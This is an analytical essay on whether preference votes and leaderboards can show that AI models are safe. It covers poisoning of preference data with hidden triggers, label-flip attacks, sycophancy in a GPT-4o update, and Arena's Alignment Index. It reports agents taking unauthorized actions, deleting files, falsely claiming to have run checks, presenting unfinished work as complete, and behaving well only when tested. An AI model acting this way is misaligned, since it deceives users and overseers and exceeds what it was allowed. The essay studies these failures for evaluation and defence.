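The closest experiment is by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries to train a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They then estimated how much each comparison helped or harmed the model's predictions on 100 other pairs, and retrained the model without the most helpful or most harmful ones.

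When comparisons were ranked by a simple measure of similarity between training and test examples, removing the 30% that looked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance. Removing the top 30% by influence scores, which also account for the curvature of the loss, reduced it only to about 56%. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

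Simple arithmetic may explain most of the collapse to chance. If 65 of every 100 labels follow the one rule the network has learned, deleting 30 of those 65 leaves 35 labels for the rule and 35 against it. Deleting the leader's wins affects a leaderboard in the same way. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested fixed percentages, so their experiment doesn't show whether deleting a much smaller set could have reversed an important preference. They also removed the original text from the data, so the reward model couldn't check whether a summary was accurate.

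Removing far more data can even improve the model. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO training on a selected 10% of prompts produced a better model than training on the full human-labelled dataset. The selection favoured prompts whose predicted preferences varied most between pairs of answers. The share of data removed is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on the model.

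A true audit would look for the smallest set of comparisons that changes a chosen result. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, did this for simple text classifiers, using influence functions to search for training examples whose removal would reverse one prediction. They often found fairly small sets. Their classifiers had a convex loss, meaning that any minimum is a global one. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, so influence estimates are less dependable, and confirming each suspected reversal requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute.

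Two newer methods check different kinds of fragility. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests finished reward models by altering their inputs in ten ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest change to a reward model's parameters that would reverse whether training encourages or discourages an answer. It then gives less weight to answers for which that change is small. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, this weighting helped most with the smallest preference dataset, which had 116,000 pairs. Neither method identifies which votes are responsible for the fragility.

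### Deliberately altered data

Altering a small share of the training data can have a large effect, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a chatbot would mention a particular company or political topic when a hidden cue appeared in the prompt. They trained 22 models with DPO and measured how much more often each mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

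Larger models were not reliably safer. These are the average increases for one family of models:

| Qwen-2.5 model | Increase in mentions of the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8 points |
| 1.5 billion | 29 points |
| 3 billion | 16 points |
| 7 billion | 31 points |
| 14 billion | 78 points |
| 32 billion | 54 points |

The effect also depended on the target, ranging from 6 to 86 points for Llama-3-8B. Without the cue, most of the models mentioned the targets almost as rarely as clean models did, so ordinary testing could easily miss the change. The alterations did more than change votes, so the 3% is not comparable with the shares in the leaderboard audits.

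Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied only flipped labels in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They used a simplified form of DPO that learns one weight for each of 384 fixed text features. Here, flipping a label changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. This matches the rule for leaderboards that flipping a decisive vote always changes its surprise by 1. A defender can therefore calculate before training which labels would do the most damage if flipped.

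Yang, Xu and Lai flipped the labels on the 30% of 160,000 comparisons with the greatest potential impact, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model's choices moved from those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. Flipping the labels moved them by 0.155. Removing the highest-impact 30% of comparisons before training reduced this to 0.018, and giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064.

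This test strongly favoured the defence because the attack flipped exactly the comparisons that the defence removed. Only clean labels remained, so the 0.018 comes from training on less data. A second attack chose its flips to push the model towards a particular behaviour. The best version of the defence left a difference of 0.118 under this attack, compared with 0.130 for a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When the attacker altered fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

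Another approach is to find the altered labels. Min, Lee and colleagues flipped labels in 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to favour long answers (6.6% of labels) or flattering ones (4.2%), and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than the other methods they tried, including asking GPT-4o. But the scores depended on a separate set of trusted comparisons chosen to expose the bias, for example by including helpful answers that were also short, so the flipped labels would be harder to find for a developer who didn't know what kind of bias to expect.

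### When annotators want different things

Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators only 63% of the time, according to a figure Wu cites. If every comparison had one right answer, and both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. But none of the labels need be wrong if people want different things.

Some of the disagreement is probably error. When Min, Lee and colleagues asked people to review 100 original HH-RLHF labels that their method had flagged as suspicious, the reviewers judged 47 to be mistakes. Because these labels weren't a random sample, the 47% figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a broader correction that flipped every label a trained model disputed, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Chatbots trained with DPO on the flipped labels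 improved more than those trained on the originals.

The improvement suggests the flips corrected more errors than they introduced. But flipping every disputed label erases any minority preference the model has failed to learn, and an average win rate can rise even if the people who hold that preference are worse off.

With one label per pair, error and disagreement can't be told apart. If 60% of labels favour formal answers over casual ones, everyone might slightly prefer formal answers and choose them 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always want formal answers and 40% never. The usual loss gives the same score gap, 0.41, in both cases. Pooling labels this way produces the Borda order on a leaderboard, and reward models have the same problem.

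We can tell the two cases apart only if the dataset records who cast each vote. If each person judges two such pairs, people with fixed tastes will choose the same kind of answer both times, while people who each choose formal answers 60% of the time will do so only 52% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional method that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range would be narrow for an answer that everyone finds acceptable and wide for one that some people love and others hate. A developer could then avoid answers whose range extends to very low scores. They reported that this approach made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The ranges are hard to estimate from single votes, though, because a 60–40 split could come from a small difference between two answers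 with narrow ranges or a larger difference between two with wide ones.

A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and a compromise, C, at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and C at 0.5. A has the higher average value, 0.6, and wins 60% of the votes. A method called MaxMin-RLHF would pick C because it is the better answer for the worst-off group. It would still pick C if the second group were only 1% of people, when A's average value would be 0.99. Protecting minorities this way can leave everyone else much worse off, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike an answer.

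### Annotators who vote strategically

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether any training method can remove the incentive to exaggerate. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other annotators do. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximizes a cautious estimate of everyone's average benefit.

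Suppose three annotators prefer formal answers by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the chatbot adopts the average, 0.43. The third annotator wants it to adopt 0.8. Voting honestly, they would choose the formal answer 69% of the time. If they chose it 87% of the time instead, their preference would look like 1.9 and the average would rise to 0.8.

The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator disagrees with all the others and claims an extreme preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The cautious-average method then chooses a chatbot with almost no value to the group, even with unlimited comparisons.

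Removing the incentive completely can also greatly reduce the average benefit. They prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one annotator's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

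Suppose ten annotators are choosing between two chatbots. Nine value the first at 1 and the second at 0. The tenth values the first at 0.99 and the second at 1. A method that always follows the tenth annotator's preference chooses the second chatbot, for an average benefit of 0.1, when the first would have given nearly 1.

This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method can do better if it leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. Their method fits a separate reward model to each annotator, takes the median of the annotators' preferences on each feature, and chooses the chatbot that does best under cautious assumptions about errors in those estimates. In the example with three annotators, the median is 0.3, and the third annotator can't raise it by exaggerating because their value of 0.8 is already above it.

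The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each annotator. The method's guaranteed performance also depends on k/√n, where k is the number of annotators. With ten times as many annotators, keeping that term constant would take 100 times as many comparisons from each one, or 1,000 times as many in total. These are upper limits, so the method may need less data in practice.

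The guarantees also assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a chatbot can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption doesn't fully hold for real answers, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

A median also doesn't reflect how much people care. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises the average benefit but leaves most students slightly worse off, so the median effect is a loss. A chatbot trained to follow the median would not mention the grant, even if every student reported honestly.

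## Safety claims that rest on preference votes

Developers and researchers also use comparisons between models as evidence about safety. They may draw three different claims from these comparisons: that people prefer a model's conduct, that the model is safer than another, or that it is safe enough to use. A fair sample of votes can establish what people prefer, at least for the version they tried. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that voters tried was not the one Meta released. Votes can show that one model is safer than another only if voters also recognize harm and vote against it. Whether a model is safe enough to use depends on how often it causes harm, how serious the harm is and how much of it is acceptable, none of which a Bradley-Terry score shows.

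Suppose a harmful answer always loses to a harmless one, and voters otherwise split evenly. If model A gives harmful answers to a share a of prompts and model B to a share b, A's win rate is 50% + (b − a)/2.

| A's harmful answers | B's harmful answers | A's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50.5% | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 51% | 50.5% | 3.5 points |

Model A is safer than model B in both rows, but in the second it is far too dangerous to release. Collecting more votes can't distinguish the two rows, because the results depend only on the difference between the models. Adding a third model with a known rate of harmful answers would show which row is correct, but someone would first have to measure that rate without votes.

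### A failure on one prompt in 1,000

Serious failures are usually rare, and rare failures barely change a score. Suppose a model matches its rivals on 999 of 1,000 prompts but fails badly on the remaining one and loses that vote. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its score by about 0.35 points. That drop is much smaller than the score's standard error, which is about 6 points after 3,000 votes.

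| Share of prompts with a bad failure | Points lost | Failures expected in 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 | 35 | 300 |

Telling a 0.35-point drop apart from chance would take about 3.8 million votes on that one model, but a careful reader of its answers to 3,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Slightly better formatting would also offset the drop if it won the model one more ordinary vote in every 2,000.

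A more robust ranking wouldn't solve this problem, because a vote against a dull poem counts as much as a vote against medical advice that could kill someone. A model could lead its nearest rival by 100 points, too large a gap to reverse by deleting a small set of votes, and still fail badly on one prompt in 1,000. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the 0.35-point drop more precise.

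Voters may even reward harmful answers. On Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts, and someone who asks for a convincing phishing email will probably prefer the model that writes one. If the harmful answer wins those votes, the model gains 0.35 points instead of losing 0.35.

### Votes on harmlessness

Asking voters specifically about harm removes some of this ambiguity. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and compared two answers at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers reported separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

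Provoking failures makes them common enough to affect the scores. A model that fails on one prompt in ten loses 35 points, which is detectable with a few thousand votes. But the result no longer shows how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

A model can also earn a high harmlessness score by refusing to answer. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, and that too much emphasis on harmlessness made models evasive.

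OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a similar comparison. Expert testers compared answers about planning violent attacks without knowing which model had written them. They judged the reasoning version of GPT-5 safer than the older o3 65% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 108 points. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was safer than o3 on those prompts, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 gave answers that would help an attacker.

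AI models can replace the human voters. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, argue that human evaluation doesn't scale, and instead have models judge one another on values such as kindness. They put the judges' trust in one another into a matrix T and find weights t that satisfy

t = tT

A model's weight is therefore the average trust the judges place in it, with more trusted judges counting for more. ValueArena, a leaderboard with a similar method, fits a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to AI judgments and also weights the judges by agreement.

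Weighting by agreement reduces the influence of an erratic judge, but it can't correct a mistake that most judges share. If four of five judges miss a subtle form of manipulation, the one that notices it may lose influence for disagreeing. The scores are still relative, so a model can rank first just because its rivals behaved worse.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

People disagree about which answers are unsafe. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked many people to rate the same conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. In one part, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

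The raters judged each conversation on its own, so their answers can support an absolute statement, such as "30% of raters consider this unsafe". With 104 ratings, that share has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A panel of three would hide most of the disagreement, because if 30% of people consider an answer unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it safe 78% of the time.

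Pairwise votes can hide the same minority. Suppose 30% of voters find A's answers harmful and choose B, while the other 70% choose A because it is more useful. A leads by 147 points, and removing a few votes won't erase that lead. If the 30% are the people A's answers insult or endanger, the lead is a poor reason to call A safer.

Even with hundreds of ratings, someone has to decide how many objections are enough to reject an answer. A developer that rejects any answer a tenth of raters consider unsafe would reject this one, while a developer that follows the majority would keep it. The ratings measure how many people object, but they can't be used to decide which policy is right.

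### Votes for flattering and confident answers

Some harmful behaviour pleases the person voting. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analysed about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's existing beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer an annotator chose. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed their mistake over a correct one.

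OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

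The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Thumbs-up ratings are not pairwise votes, but both reward whatever pleases people at the time. Removing a few careless ratings would not have helped if most users sincerely liked the flattery.

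Confident errors may win votes in the same way. Surge AI describes an Arena vote for an answer about *The Wizard of Oz* that invented a line for Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. Surge also suggests that the wrong answer about cake pans won because it looked more confident. This is Surge's interpretation, since the vote doesn't record a reason. Two selected examples also can't show how often voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one.

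In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference. Correcting for accuracy could change scores far more than rare failures do. If flattery wins a model 55% of the votes against an equally good rival, the model gains 35 points, a hundred times what it would lose by failing badly on one prompt in 1,000.

### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of how AI agents behave when they do real work for users. According to Arena, its Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's latest funding, lists three kinds of failure that the Index measures:

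- **Unauthorized actions.** The agent does something the user didn't ask for.
- **False attribution.** The agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion.** The agent falsely claims to have finished a task.

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena reports that alignment is improving across generations, but that even leading models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

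The Index probably doesn't use pairwise votes. The menu on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) lists Alignment among the agent rankings, separately from the chat leaderboards. When Arena launched the agent rankings in June, it said they use signals from individual sessions instead of votes between two answers. We therefore can't use audits of pairwise votes to judge how fragile the Index is. In its short summary of the Index, Arena doesn't specify whether people or AI models identify the failures in a session, so we also don't know whose errors might affect the results.

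Arena's other agent rankings depend partly on users' reactions, such as clicks on approve and disapprove buttons and whether users praise or complain about the work. An agent that falsely claims to have finished may earn praise if the user doesn't check. Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A separate measure of deceptive completion can catch cases that users miss, as long as its labels don't rely on users noticing the deception.

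The June method, which Arena updated in November, assigns models to sessions at random. It then estimates how much each model improves the outcome compared with a baseline mix of models. Some users bring harder or riskier tasks, and without random assignment, a model that received more of those tasks could look worse than it is.

But the result is again a comparison. A model that makes false claims in 2% of sessions, against a baseline of 3%, has the same advantage of 1 percentage point as a model with a rate of 32% against a baseline of 33%. If the Index uses this method, readers need the failure rates as well as the scores to judge whether any model is safe enough.

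Rare failures are hard to measure even without votes. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. A model that fails badly in one session out of 1,000 would have about three failures, and a model that fails twice as often would have about seven. By chance, the safer model would have at least as many failures as the other about 18% of the time. Counting failures is still far more informative than collecting votes. Detecting the lower failure rate would take about 3.8 million votes on the model, and detecting the higher one nearly a million.

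### Safety leaderboards that count failures

Arena published absolute failure rates on 3 December 2026, in its first safety ranking for agents. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment with no internet access. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

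On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Inkling was the safest of the 15, but it still helped with about one dangerous request in 28, which may be too often for some uses.

When each request was run five times, MiniMax's model complied at least once on 68.3% of requests. If it had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each run, that figure would be about 95%. The model must therefore have refused some requests reliably while complying with others repeatedly. A developer could use that pattern to find gaps in the model's safety training, but a single score would not show it.

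The final answer could also be misleading. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases the agent eventually refused but had already taken an action, which a voter who saw only the refusal would miss. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first responded in words.

These results also suggest roughly how little ordinary votes reflect such differences. The 735 requests made up about one in 245 of the conversations Arena searched. Suppose dangerous requests are that common in ordinary votes, voters always prefer a refusal to compliance, and Inkling and the MiniMax model are otherwise equally good. The difference in safety would then separate their scores by only about 0.6 points. Even if dangerous requests were ten times as common, the gap would be about 6 points, less than the leader's 7-point margin in November.

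Arena calls the safety ranking a preview. It covers no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and involved no live users who could argue with a refusal. AI judges can also be biased. In separate research, Arena found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Any safety ranking that uses AI judges should compare their decisions with people's, especially on the failures. If failures are rare, a judge that labels everything safe will be right most of the time.

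*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios involving conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that built up over several turns. It used AI judges validated against human annotations. Models that scored well in one category, such as honesty, tended to score well in others, such as accepting correction. This gives some support for an overall ranking, but even the best models had gaps in specific categories.

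A preference vote can't distinguish a minor annoyance from a deleted database, so severity needs a separate label. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* presents an AI judge that marks whether a coding session contains a given misbehaviour, whether the decision was difficult, and whether the case was severe. A session counts as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse.

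Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that addresses the problem of evasive models by measuring how reliably models both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals withstand common ways of tricking a model. A model that refuses everything could top a ranking based only on harmlessness votes, but it should do badly on part of this index.

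### The case for preference evidence

Preference platforms have a major advantage over fixed tests because their users keep bringing new problems. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Some of those users will ask about situations that no test designer thought of. The dangerous requests in Arena's agent safety ranking came from conversations like these.

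Fixed tests also become less reliable if models can recognize them. In the funding announcement that IT之家 quotes, Arena argues that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model can detect that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral party to check how models behave in real use. Arena has a commercial interest in this argument, but a model that behaves well only during tests could indeed pass every fixed scenario and still harm users.

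The GPT-4o update offers some support for using evidence from real users, who noticed within days of the release flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed. But they reported it by describing strange conversations and posting examples, whereas the earlier ratings had helped cause the problem. Users' written complaints can therefore reveal a harm that doesn't show up in their average rating.

Votes can also help investigators decide which conversations to read. Suppose a strong model wins 90% of 3,000 votes against weaker opponents and loses all three votes in which it fails badly. Investigators would find all three failures by reading its 300 losses, a tenth of the conversations. They would still need to sample the wins, because people sometimes vote for harmful answers.

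Developers already combine several other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators look for bad behaviour. The list does not include preference votes, but the conversations people vote on could suggest new cases for all three methods.
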